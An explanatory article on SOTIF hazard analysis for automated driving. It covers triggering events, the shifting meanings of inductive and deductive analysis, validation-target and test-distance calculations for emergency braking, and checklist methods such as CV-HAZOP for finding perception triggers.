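# Deductive and inductive hazard analysis for learned driving systems

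## Triggering events and the two meanings of "inductive" and "deductive"

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a product could hurt someone before it does. For car electronics, this long meant looking for faults such as a dead sensor, a shorted wire or a software bug. Cars that brake, steer or drive themselves add another danger. They use cameras, radar and software to build a picture of the road, and developers train much of that software on data instead of writing it as rules. The picture can be wrong even when every part works as designed. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from such limits and from foreseeable misuse.

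*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a one-sentence example. A car is driving on a highway with automated emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Although nothing in the car is broken, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes at "X g for Y seconds" (ISO left the numbers open).

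### From the sign to the collision

The *triggering event* is the condition on the road that sets off the system's reaction. ISO's example is the road-sign case, but the sentence combines a condition, a mistake and a manoeuvre, and a reader could take any of them for the trigger. ISO (2022), the full international standard that replaced the 2019 specification, keeps the example and clarifies that the trigger, now called a "triggering condition", is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. A road sign alone hardly qualifies, since the car passes hundreds of them without braking. A sign on the outside of a bend might, because it stands straight ahead of the car for a second or two. ISO also allows for several conditions that come together gradually, so the system may react to the sign only when the asphalt is also wet and the sun is low.

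The trigger exposes a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in a system that has no fault. ISO calls it an insufficiency of specification when the specification omits something, such as an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. The braking system in the example has a performance insufficiency, perhaps inaccurate perception or a misclassification by the algorithm. Another car with a better classifier can pass the same sign in the same light without slowing down.

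The next term is *hazardous behaviour*, such as the vehicle braking hard with nothing in front of it. ISO uses the phrase throughout the 2022 standard but never defines it. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) define it as a concrete action of the vehicle that extends over time, is visible from outside as movement, and brings at least one hazard with it.

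A *hazard* is the potential source of harm that the behaviour creates. Here it is a sudden loss of speed that a driver behind would have no reason to expect, and it exists even on an empty road. When another car is close behind, there is a *hazardous event*, ISO's term for a hazard combined with a particular traffic situation. *Harm* follows only if the driver behind cannot stop in time, and ISO's assessment of this case lists a rear-end collision as the possible consequence.

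Distinguishing these links is useful because engineers can break the chain in different places. They can retrain the classifier to address the insufficiency, or they can limit how hard the system may brake, as ISO suggests. With the limit, the system still misclassifies the sign as a vehicle and slows the car, but less sharply, so the driver behind has a better chance of avoiding a collision.

A person's actions can also be a trigger. If a driver switches on a highway function in a city, the car may not react to a stop sign. ISO classifies this as direct misuse and treats it as a potential trigger. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a highway assistant can't correct the car's mistakes but doesn't trigger them, so ISO classifies this separately as indirect misuse.

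### What ISO 26262 leaves out

Carmakers already had a standard for the safety of electronics, ISO 26262, when ISO took up SOTIF. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. An engineer who applies it describes what the system should do, then looks for ways that random hardware failures or systematic faults, such as software bugs, could make it deviate from that description. The engineer doesn't check whether the described behavior is itself safe, because the ISO 26262 series assumes that it is, as ISO states in the introduction to the 2022 SOTIF standard.

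ISO holds that functional insufficiencies need measures of their own. It acknowledges that the misidentification could also be read as a systematic fault, since the designers surely intended the car to tell signs from vehicles. Separate measures still seem right, because a detector that gets nearly every sign right has no faulty line of code that a programmer could find and correct, as there would be with an ordinary bug. Whatever the developers change to fix one sign may also make the detector less accurate elsewhere.

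Written rules can cause the same problem. In another of ISO's examples from 2019, an algorithm detects a person on a skateboard and classifies the person as a pedestrian. A plausibility check, working as designed, then discards the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. ISO's remedy is a collision-mitigation braking system whose sensing and processing are independent of the object detector.

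The difference also shows in how engineers decide they have done enough. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and use these ratings to derive an automotive safety integrity level, which determines how strict the development must be. SOTIF analysis produces no such level. The same ratings can help set the amount of testing, but a team needs a *validation target*, the value that testing must reach before release, to decide when to stop.

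### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO represents the task as a map that sorts scenarios into four areas by whether anyone has identified them and whether the system handles them safely. A scenario is a stretch of traffic that unfolds over some time. Area 1 holds the known safe scenarios, Area 2 the known unsafe ones and Area 3 the unknown unsafe ones. ISO includes Area 4, the unknown safe scenarios, for completeness and makes no further use of it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) uses the 2022 wording, which replaces the 2019 text's "unsafe" with "hazardous".

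The bend with the road sign starts in Area 3, before anyone has noticed the problem. When a test driver reports that the car braked for no reason and engineers trace the braking to the sign, the scenario moves to Area 2. They then improve the classifier, or restrict the function so that it no longer acts on that kind of detection, and the scenario moves to Area 1, provided the fix has not made another scenario unsafe.

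ISO asks engineers to shrink both dangerous areas. They can test each scenario in Area 2 explicitly, and should use technical measures to make that area acceptably small. They should shrink Area 3 as far as an acceptable level of effort allows. ISO suggests imagining the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios that fall into it. This works well enough for the known areas, whose scenarios can be counted, but the scenarios in Area 3 are unknown, so the claim that it is small has to rest on indirect evidence, such as a long run of test driving without an unexpected hazard, or a systematic analysis that stopped finding anything new. The proportion also doesn't measure risk, because one unknown scenario that occurs every morning on a commuter road matters more than a thousand that occur only during a solar eclipse.

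### The conflict of terms

The split between known and unknown scenarios is where the words "deductive" and "inductive" come in, and where they start to cause confusion.

In clause 6.5 of the 2019 specification, ISO illustrates how the validation target depends on the method. Deductive analysis requires a list of all known and relevant triggering events, and the target is to cover every event on the list. Inductive analysis searches for previously unknown triggering events, and the target is a stated statistical confidence that the data support the hypothesis of no unreasonable risk. This is close to how logicians use the words. In logic, deduction draws out what follows from given premises, while induction generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones, roughly as a team does when it infers from a million kilometres without incident that the next million will be the same.

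Reliability engineers use the same two words for the direction in which an analysis runs. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one component at a time, supposes that it fails in a particular way and traces the consequences up to the whole system. Reliability engineers call this inductive, and *Functional Safety Analysis*, the testing company UL's introduction to the analyses that ISO 26262 requires, also describes inductive analysis as bottom-up. Fault tree analysis, which they call deductive, starts at the top with one unwanted event, such as "the car brakes without cause". The analyst asks what could cause that event, then what could bring about those causes, and joins them with AND and OR gates until the remaining events need no further explanation.

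In 2022, ISO used "inductive" for the analysis of already identified causes, which it had called "deductive" in 2019. According to Graubohm and colleagues, Annex B.3.3 of the new standard recommends both a deductive analysis, which starts from possible unsafe behaviour in the intended operating environment and identifies the functional insufficiencies behind it, and an inductive analysis of triggering conditions. The inductive analysis thus starts from causes that have already been identified and examines how they would affect the system.

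The change is easy to understand, because SOTIF guidance refers engineers to FMEA and fault trees, as Adee notes in a thesis on highly automated driving, and people who learned those methods learned the vocabulary with them. The 2019 text may have contained both senses. ISO allows inductive and deductive methods to support the analysis of triggering events in a note to clause 7.2, and recommends FMEA and fault trees by name in a note to clause 5.3, which suggests the reliability engineer's meaning. The German carmakers' association, VDA (2025), found the two terms troublesome enough to give "Inductive vs. deductive methods" its own definition in a volume on risk analysis for software-based functions.

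Discussions of "inductive" and "deductive" analysis mix up two separate questions. The first is whether the analyst reasons from a cause to its consequences or from a consequence back to its causes. The second is whether the analyst takes the set of triggering events as given or treats it as still open. The answers are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Set of triggers taken as given | Set of triggers still open |
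|---|---|---|
| **Cause to effect** | FMEA applied to listed triggers; event trees; a test for each listed trigger. *2019: deductive. 2022: inductive.* | Long-distance test driving; automated search in simulation. *2019: inductive. 2022: inductive.* |
| **Effect to cause** | Fault tree whose lowest events all come from the list. *2019: deductive. 2022: deductive.* | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA); tracing a recorded incident back to an unlisted cause. *2019: inductive. 2022: deductive.* |

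The two vocabularies give the same label in two cells and opposite labels in the other two, and much everyday SOTIF work falls into the latter. Suppose an engineer starts from low sun, which ISO listed in 2019 as a problem for video cameras. She works out that it dazzles the camera and follows the effect through to a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect. Her analysis is deductive by the 2019 text and inductive by the 2022 text. If a colleague starts from an unexplained braking in a test log and works back to a sign that nobody had thought of, his analysis is inductive by the 2019 text and deductive by the 2022 text.

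Some methods don't fit neatly in the table. Test driving runs from cause to effect, since people watch how the car responds to whatever it meets on the road, but strictly speaking it isn't reasoning. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts in the middle of the causal chain. A team applies guide words such as "too late" to each function to identify deviations, then considers what could cause each deviation and what it would lead to. In clause 7.2 of the 2019 text, ISO has engineers work in parallel from the known limitations of a component to scenarios that would expose them, and from known road conditions to limitations that those conditions would expose. Both routes start from something known, but ISO expects the combination to help find unknown triggers as well.

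STPA examines unsafe control actions in a model of who controls what. It belongs in the open column only to the extent that its users think of causes that were not already on the list. Because it produces no statistics, a team can use it to add causes to the list but not to argue that those still missing are rare. It therefore meets only half of what ISO meant by inductive analysis in 2019.

From here on, *deductive analysis* has its 2019 meaning of working through a list of known triggering events, and *inductive analysis* means searching for unknown ones, with the search judged by statistical evidence. The phrases *cause-to-effect* and *effect-to-cause* describe direction clearly enough. The 2019 sense is more useful because the validation target a team can hope to meet depends on whether the list is closed, not on the direction of the analysis.

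The official wording is still changing. ISO has withdrawn *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the only one of the two texts known to use "inductive" and "deductive" in the sense of clause 6.5. That clause was titled "Specification of a validation target" in the 2019 text and "Specification of acceptance criteria for the residual risk" in the 2022 standard. The new title does not by itself prove that ISO dropped the example, but the example fits less naturally under it, since an acceptance criterion sets how much risk is tolerable and the example is about choosing a method.

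A second edition of the standard is in preparation. *Road vehicles*, the project entry at the German standards institute DIN, dates its start to 14 October 2025. The new draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered stage 20.20, where experts begin to study a working draft, on 3 July 2026. This is well before any public vote, and the 2022 standard remains current. The same subcommittee is also revising the vocabulary of functional safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, also a working draft, was at stage 20.60 on 3 March 2026. The two revisions would give the experts a convenient opportunity to settle the terms.

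### Why the lists contain conditions and not failures

FMEA and ISO 26262 need a written account of what each part should do, because a failure is a departure from that account. No such account exists for a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view that the only way to fully specify a perception system is to define its training set, and that nobody can therefore fully verify the system. Thousands of pictures labelled "pedestrian" show what the developers had in mind, but they don't define what should count as a pedestrian in a picture unlike any of them.

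Patel and colleagues note that such components can react unpredictably to new events or behave inconsistently when the inputs are similar. These descriptions are too general to provide entries for a table of failure modes, because they don't specify which events or inputs cause the problem. An engineer can instead list specific conditions, such as a low sun or a sign on the outside of a bend, and test how the component responds.

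## The emergency-braking example in the 2019 ISO specification

In the 2019 specification, ISO applies such a list to an automated emergency braking system, then works out how far a company should drive this kind of system to find triggers that aren't on the list. Annex A contains the list and sets a *coverage target*, which a team meets by testing every entry and finding each result acceptable. Annexes B and C cover the driving and set a *statistical target*, which the team meets by showing, at a stated confidence, that the hazardous behaviour occurs less often than a set limit. The 2022 standard keeps this division, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

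### Manhole covers, tunnels and a beverage can

The system in Annex A uses radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead. A manhole cover, a tunnel or a beverage can returns a radar echo, and the software could mistake the echo for an obstacle. In ISO's example, the car is in heavy traffic. If it brakes needlessly, the driver behind may be too close to avoid a collision, and the driver of the braking car can do nothing about it.

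At first ISO judges these triggers unacceptable because the collision could be too severe. The engineers respond by limiting how hard or how long the system may brake. They then check the known triggers on a test track, in simulation or during a long test drive, and repeat these checks in every new project. Only one known scenario remains, in which the car still detects a moving beverage can and reacts to it. ISO accepts this because it assumes that moving cans very rarely appear in front of a vehicle.

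The team has met its coverage target. Each entry has a test result and, where the car still responds incorrectly, a stated reason for accepting it. This record is useful, especially to the next project, whose engineers won't have to rediscover that manhole covers reflect radar. But the result also depends on decisions for which Annex A contains no rule.

"Tunnel", for instance, is a single item, although tunnels differ in width, curvature and ceiling equipment, all of which could alter the echo. ISO doesn't specify how many tunnels a car must pass through before an engineer may tick off the entry. The team also decides how long the list is, since ISO offers the three items only as examples, and a shorter list makes the coverage target easier to meet.

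The can is the clearest case of judgement, since Annex A gives no number for "very low". Replacing this assumption with a calculation would require data on how often cans roll or blow into the path of cars, and how often the braking ends in a collision. The example also fits awkwardly with the release rules in clause 12, which recommend "acceptance" only if the team observed no unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. A team that did observe such behaviour can still get "conditional acceptance" if it provides evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. Read strictly, a known reaction to a moving can belongs in the conditional category, but Annex A concludes that the residual risk is acceptable.

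Annex A also includes a long test drive, representative of the target market, to gather statistical evidence about triggers that are still unknown. Annex B covers how long this drive should be.

### The permitted rate of false braking

ISO starts from the principle that drivers of cars with emergency braking should not face a higher risk of a rear-end collision than drivers of cars without it. To estimate the existing risk from accident statistics, an analyst multiplies the number of cars by the average distance each covers in a year, then divides by the number of rear-end collisions in that year.

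ISO does not specify the numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a country has 30 million cars that each cover 12,000 km a year, for a total of 360 billion km. With 60,000 rear-end collisions a year, there is one collision for every 6 million km.

Most false activations don't end in a collision, because often nobody is close behind. ISO estimates the share that do with a simulation of two cars travelling one behind the other at the same speed. The front car brakes for no reason. The program draws the gap between the cars and the reaction time of the driver behind at random from known distributions, works out whether the cars collide, and repeats this many times. If 10% of the simulated activations end in a collision (also an invented figure), ten false activations cause one collision on average. The system may then brake falsely ten times in 6 million km, or once in 600,000 km:

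distance per false activation = distance per collision × share of false activations that end in a collision

ISO does this separately for each speed limit because the outcome of a false activation depends heavily on the cars' speed. The invented figures combine all speeds. The system in Annex B works only between 5 and 80 km/h, brakes at up to 0.9 g and may reduce the speed by no more than 50 km/h.

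Under the formula, if the braking limit from Annex A cuts the share of activations that end in a collision from 10% to 5%, the system may brake falsely as often as once every 300,000 km and stay within the permitted risk. The team then needs only half the test driving, even though the radar is no less prone to error.

ISO adds an "assurance coefficient" to keep the team from underestimating the distance it has to drive, so the coefficient must increase that distance. ISO gives accidents after justified braking as an example of what the coefficient should account for. The 60,000 collisions include some in which the driver in front braked for a good reason, and these inflate the rate used to judge needless braking. If they make up half of the total, only 30,000 collisions remain. The distance per collision doubles to 12 million km, and the system may brake falsely only once in 1.2 million km.

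*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reworks the same example from the 2022 standard, where two factors serve this purpose. A safety factor above 1 makes the limit stricter than the accident statistics alone would. A second factor, below 1, corrects for the collisions that followed justified braking. Separate factors are easier to check because an analyst can estimate the correction from data but has to choose the safety factor.

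A bigger problem with the yardstick is that, at the permitted rate, false braking alone would cause one rear-end collision per 6 million km, as many as already happen. The total would stay level only if the system also prevented every existing collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that emergency braking typically can't do this, and suggest another correction factor. If the system prevented half of the existing collisions and caused false-braking collisions at the full permitted rate, the total would rise by half. To keep the total level, it could brake falsely only once per 1.2 million km.

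In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object that the corresponding calculation in the 2022 standard treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm. A car that brakes too late for a real obstacle also causes a rear-end collision, so false braking and late braking would have to share one limit. They also doubt that a team can take quantities such as the 10% share from general field data, because such quantities can depend on the system itself. For example, if the radar's false detections occur mostly in tunnels, and traffic there runs close together, a simulation with average gaps will give too low a share.

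### How far to drive without an event

Suppose the test car covers 600,000 km and never brakes falsely. Its true rate of false braking might be below the limit, or the car might have been lucky. The team can work out how much to allow for luck by using the stopping rule in Annex C, which ISO took from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on testing safety-critical software.

If false activations occur independently of each other and at a constant rate λ, their number in a distance d follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of none at all is e^(−λd). A car that brakes falsely exactly once per 600,000 km on average therefore has a probability of e^(−1), or 37%, of getting through 600,000 km without an event. To bring this down to 5%, the team needs a distance at which e^(−λd) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the general rule:

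distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the car has to drive three times the permitted interval, or 1.8 million km, without braking falsely once. (The sentence that introduces the formula in 2019 has the test demonstrate a rate "greater than or equal to" the limit. This must be a slip, and Putze and colleagues describe the 2022 rule with "lower or equal".)

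If one false activation occurs during the test, the team has to add the probability of exactly one event to that of none. The condition becomes e^(−x)(1 + x) = 0.05, where x is the test distance divided by the permitted interval. The solution is x ≈ 4.7, which corresponds to a test distance of about 2.8 million km.

| Confidence | Distance with no false activation | Distance with one false activation |
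|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.6 million km | 1.3 million km |
| 90% | 1.4 million km | 2.3 million km |
| 95% | 1.8 million km | 2.8 million km |
| 99% | 2.8 million km | 4.0 million km |

The 63% row corresponds to Annex B, which sets the amount of data to collect equal to the permitted interval, here 600,000 km. ISO suggests that the simulation may be conservative enough to make further statistical confidence unnecessary. If it is not, the team can use the assurance coefficient to add confidence. A coefficient of 3 would give 1.8 million km, the same as the stopping rule at 95%, but the coefficient could then no longer be used to correct for justified braking.

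The 95% means that a car with a false-braking rate above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread it as the probability that the car is good enough. Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula to a Bayesian derivation, which allows this more natural reading if all possible rates were considered equally plausible before the test. Few engineers who had spent years improving a braking system would make that assumption.

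The test is also hard to pass. A car with half the permitted rate of false braking has only a 22% chance of driving 1.8 million km without a false braking event. For a 90% chance of passing, it must brake falsely no more than about once in 17 million km, 28 times less often than the limit allows. To be confident of passing, a manufacturer therefore needs a system far better than the target requires, or must be willing to repeat the test.

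Extending a test after a false activation makes it easier to pass. Suppose a team plans for 1.8 million km, sees one false activation, and decides to carry on to 2.8 million km because the table allows one event at that distance. A car exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out such extensions in a conventional hypothesis test. The team has to decide beforehand how many events it will tolerate, and start again if there are more. They add that statisticians dispute whether the Bayesian version avoids the problem. Even in that version, ISO warns, an early event can leave the team with more driving than a new test would require. If the car brakes falsely after 100,000 km, it still has about 2.7 million km to go, far more than if the team had fixed the problem and started again.

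### What counts as a false activation

When the team allows no events, one disputed event decides the outcome. ISO wants the company to define unintended behaviour and the criterion for resetting the distance counter before testing. In Annex B, the hazardous scenario is emergency braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) uses a test that doesn't depend on what a driver would think. The analyst reconstructs what would have happened if the car had not slowed down, and classifies the system's prediction of a collision as false if none would have occurred. This test and ISO's definition can classify the same activation differently. For example, when a child runs towards the road and stops at the kerb, an attentive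 driver would want to brake, so the activation isn't false by ISO's definition. It is false by the reconstruction because no collision would have occurred.

Human review is another option. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), an expert team reviewed every activation logged in a learned braking system's first 10 million km and double-checked whether it was justified. The paper uses the ratio of justified to false activations as its measure. Comparison with a target like the one in Annex B would require the number of false activations per kilometre, because a system can have a good ratio just from driving where real emergencies are common.

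In Annex B, ISO assumes that the team has already dealt with the known triggers. If a can rolls in front of the car during the long test drive and the car brakes, the team could exclude the event as known and accepted. It would then have to reserve part of the permitted rate for braking caused by cans, since a rear-end collision does the same harm whether or not the manufacturer knew about the trigger.

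### Three assumptions behind the distance

The formula requires a constant rate of false activations, driving that represents real use, and software that stays the same throughout.

The rate is constant only as an average over a mix of driving conditions. ISO's example of a data collection plan has 50% of the driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, with 65% in dry weather and 5% in fog, although the weather figures add up to only 97%. Of 1.8 million km, 90,000 would be in fog. Suppose the system brakes falsely once per 100,000 km in fog and never otherwise. Its overall rate would be one false activation per 2 million km, well within the limit, but its rate in fog would be six times the limit. It would have a 41% chance of passing the test.

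Representative driving also requires different roads. Test cars that cover 1.8 million km by repeating a 500 km route complete it 3,600 times. They may meet varied traffic and weather, but they pass the same signs, tunnels and bridges each time. The laps therefore provide little evidence about structures elsewhere and can't be counted as independent tests of them.

A team might prefer difficult routes, where it expects to find more problems per kilometre. ISO allows it to consider how critical the routes are when it sets the test length, but the rate observed on difficult routes does not apply to ordinary driving. *Importance sampling*, a statistical method that gives less weight to conditions the test deliberately overrepresents, could correct for this. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that applied it to real test driving. To use it, a team would need to know how common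 each combination of road, weather and traffic is, which is difficult when so many features can affect the system.

ISO expects the average distance between unintended behaviours to rise as developers fix problems in the software and to drop when they add a feature. Kilometres driven with an earlier version therefore don't automatically count towards the target, and they are especially hard to carry over after developers retrain a learned component.

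### The same formula for fatal accidents

The example works because rear-end collisions are fairly common and most false activations are harmless, so the permitted interval is short. The permitted interval between deaths is much longer. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), examined how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs for the report's best-known figure as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence and no failures. Dividing 3.0 by the death rate gives the 275 million miles that RAND published, or about 440 million km. RAND used the binomial distribution, which makes practically no difference for events this rare. The distance is almost 250 times that required in the invented false-braking test.

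Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. The formula shows why, since a fleet with the same fatality rate as American drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death. The figure of 275 million miles reflects the fatality rate and fleets of that period, but the reasoning applies to any rare harm.

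Betschinske and colleagues consider a distance derived in this way infeasible for cars that do more of the driving themselves. They quote a draft ISO document on automated driving, which suggests that Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask a person to take over, need about as much real-world test driving as today's Level 2 assistants, which a driver has to supervise. That amount would be practical, but the formula doesn't support it.

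ISO concedes in Annex C that the distance can be impractical and allows teams to replace some of it with simulated kilometres and knowledge of similar systems. Another idea is to count false collision predictions, which happen more often than false braking. An emergency braking system predicts a collision before deciding whether to brake, and many false predictions may never lead to braking. If at most 1 in 100 does, the team only has to show that false predictions occur less than once in 6,000 km, which should take tens of thousands of kilometres instead of millions.

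To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 false predictions leads to braking, the team needs about 300 false predictions without a single braking. At one false prediction per 6,000 km, collecting them takes 1.8 million km, so the test distance is no shorter than before. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run the new software on recordings from older cars. This could shorten the drive considerably, but only if the team can show that the false predictions in the old recordings resemble those the new car would make on the road. They examined ten ways of reducing the test distance and concluded that none could fully replace real driving.

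### A structure that always triggers the braking

Under clause 7.3 of the ISO specification, the probability of a hazardous event must be below the validation target, and there must be no "systematically unacceptable scenario" for a specific vehicle. ISO's example is a particular structure that always causes the emergency braking system to brake excessively. Such a structure can make the system unacceptable even if the fleet as a whole encounters it so rarely that the average rate is low.

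In the invented country, a system could meet the average limit and still brake falsely every time a car reached a particular place. If all 30 million cars had the system, the limit of one false activation per 600,000 km would permit 600,000 false activations a year. Suppose 100 cars cross a certain metal bridge each day and every one brakes hard on it. This adds 36,500 false activations a year, only 6% of what the limit permits. A test drive of 1.8 million km, spread over the country's roads in proportion to traffic, would have an 83% chance of missing the bridge. But someone who crosses it on the way to work and back would experience more than 400 false activations a year.

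A low fleet average does not reduce the risk to this commuter, and it is hard to see how a manufacturer that knew about the problem could defend leaving it in place. The car may well react every time it meets a moving can, but the same driver does not meet one each morning, so the risk is low for individual drivers as well as on average.

No amount of driving without an event can show that such a bridge doesn't exist. Once engineers suspect metal bridges, they can drive over many of them with different cars and recreate the radar echo on a test track, as ISO recommends in Annex D. "Metal bridge" then becomes an entry on the list, with its own coverage target. In the 2022 wording that Putze and colleagues quote, the condition applies only to a "known scenario" and protects "specific road users". This wording more clearly includes the driver behind the commuter, but it doesn't cover a bridge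 that nobody has noticed.

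## Building a list of triggering events for a perception system

Engineers want to identify triggers such as the metal bridge before a car brakes on one. One way is to go through the perception system part by part and ask how the world could differ from what the designers expected. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) does this for cameras. It adapts HAZOP, the guide-word method from the chemical industry, and provides a public checklist of 947 things that can go wrong between a scene and the software that interprets it.

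They call the entries "visual hazards", using the word more loosely than ISO does. A visual hazard is any circumstance that causes the vision system to lose information about the scene. Many entries, such as fog, can be triggering events for a car with a camera, but whether the car then does something dangerous depends on the rest of the system. Others, such as a cracked lens, are faults and fall under ISO 26262.

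### Guide words and the path of light

In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team might combine the item "valve", the parameter "flow" and the guide words "too much", then discuss what would happen. The example comes from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), which also points out that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Zendel and colleagues also had to adapt the guide words for cameras. They kept the seven basic ones, including "no", "more" and "other than", and added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower".

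The analysts divide the system into seven locations along the path of light: the light source, the medium (usually air), single objects that reflect the light, groups of such objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm that receives its data. Each location has parameters, and the analysts apply every guide word to every parameter.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Effect on the vision system |
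|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Object, texture | No | The surface is completely uniform | No reliable points to match between two images |
| Group of objects, position | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | Confusion of one object with another |
| Group of objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | A mirrored scene that the software takes for real |

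Fog, entry 183 in a later edition of the checklist, illustrates how an analyst derives an entry. The analyst starts with the medium and picks one of its five parameters, transparency, which Zendel and colleagues define as the dimming of light per unit of distance. Applying the guide word "less" to transparency means the air is optically thicker than expected.

The analyst then works out that distant objects fade first, because light dims more the farther it travels through fog. If the fog lets half the light through every 50 m (an invented figure), a quarter of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera directly, and a sixteenth from a car 200 m away. The finished entry describes fog or haze that reduces visibility depending on the distance from the observer. A test engineer can use it to create a series of pictures of one street in thickening fog.

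Applying other guide words to the same starting point leads to different conditions. "Spatial aperiodic" could suggest drifting patches of fog, and "more" could suggest air so clear that distant hills look close.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three contributors worked through each location and then compared their results. Some combinations made no sense to anyone, while others had several meanings, so the 884 combinations produced 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. Another team of the same size might well have produced a different list. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that a HAZOP study depends greatly on the analysts' ability.

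### Checking test images against the list

A team can use the checklist to see whether its test images are hard enough. Zendel and colleagues did this for stereo vision, in which software estimates distances by matching points between the images of two cameras. Six experts dismissed 552 of the checklist's 947 entries as irrelevant and could not judge another 106 from the images alone. They looked for the remaining 289 in three popular datasets.

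They found 34 of the relevant hazards in the 2006 Middlebury dataset and 57 in the 2014 one, both of which show indoor scenes, and 76 in KITTI, which shows streets. KITTI therefore contained the most, but only 26% of the total. At least 122 hazards were missing from all three datasets. Overexposure and occlusion were common, but the datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together.

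Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the entries made the software less accurate. They marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. Depending on the algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times that of the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.

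The KITTI results were the most erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances has trouble with some of the same things as the cameras, including reflections and very dark materials. It measured 46% of the pixels in the whole images but only 37% in the marked areas. A team that scores its software only where it has reference measurements tends to leave out the hardest parts of the image.

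In a second check, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, addressed the problem that analysts interpreted the checklist's general entries differently. They rewrote about 750 entries as 117 precise descriptions of what a stereo image has to contain. They found 48 of these in the datasets they examined and 50 in none, and appear to have set the other 19 aside as disputed or unusable. The missing cases included clouds of pollen or leaves, and dried mud on one of the two lenses. Every algorithm they ran, including a trained neural network, did worse on images with hazards.

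KITTI's coverage was much lower this time, at 14 of the 117 entries (12%), even though the analysts had added a second KITTI dataset to the one from 2015. They had merged duplicates, removed extreme cases and required the hazard to affect a large enough part of the image. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the list and the rule for counting an entry as covered.

In the 2017 check, an entry counted as covered if there was one suitable image for it. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that representative statistics need more images, and recommend image series of increasing difficulty to find the point at which an algorithm fails. Few teams would have the resources to do this for the whole checklist. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) selects 954 safety-related entries from the checklist, which by then had 1,470 entries, and applies its own method to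 eight image transformations.

### One event at a time

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) begins with the particular vehicle, because an engineer can't learn from a general checklist how fog will affect it. The method comes from the Austrian research company Virtual Vehicle, and the example is the company's robot SPIDER, which has a laser scanner (lidar) at each corner and an automatic emergency brake. The operational design domain is a dry one-way road in clear weather, with a stationary object at the end.

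The analysts keep potential triggering events in a database that branches from general categories to specific conditions, for example from weather to snow to heavy snow. They add one event at a time to the operational design domain so they can trace any hazard to its cause. They then discuss with the developers which part of the function the event affects: sensing, the perception algorithm, the decision or the actuation.

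Heavy snow can shorten the lidar's range so much that the robot brakes too late. Heavy rain wets the asphalt, which lengthens the braking distance. In heavy fog, the lidar software may mistake droplets for an object and brake unnecessarily. Fog has the opposite effect on cameras, where it hides real objects, so a team using both sensors needs two entries for fog.

These are expert judgements, but the published figures for the robot allow a rough check. It drives at 50 km/h, takes 1 second to respond, and starts an emergency stop when an object comes within this distance:

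distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration the robot can reach while responding (2 m/s²) and b the braking it can count on (5 m/s²). The result is about 40 m. A robot that holds its speed while responding needs only 33 m to stop, which leaves 7 m to spare. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², it stops in 38 m, still short of the object. It hits the object only if the road is so slippery that braking falls below about 3.7 m/s².

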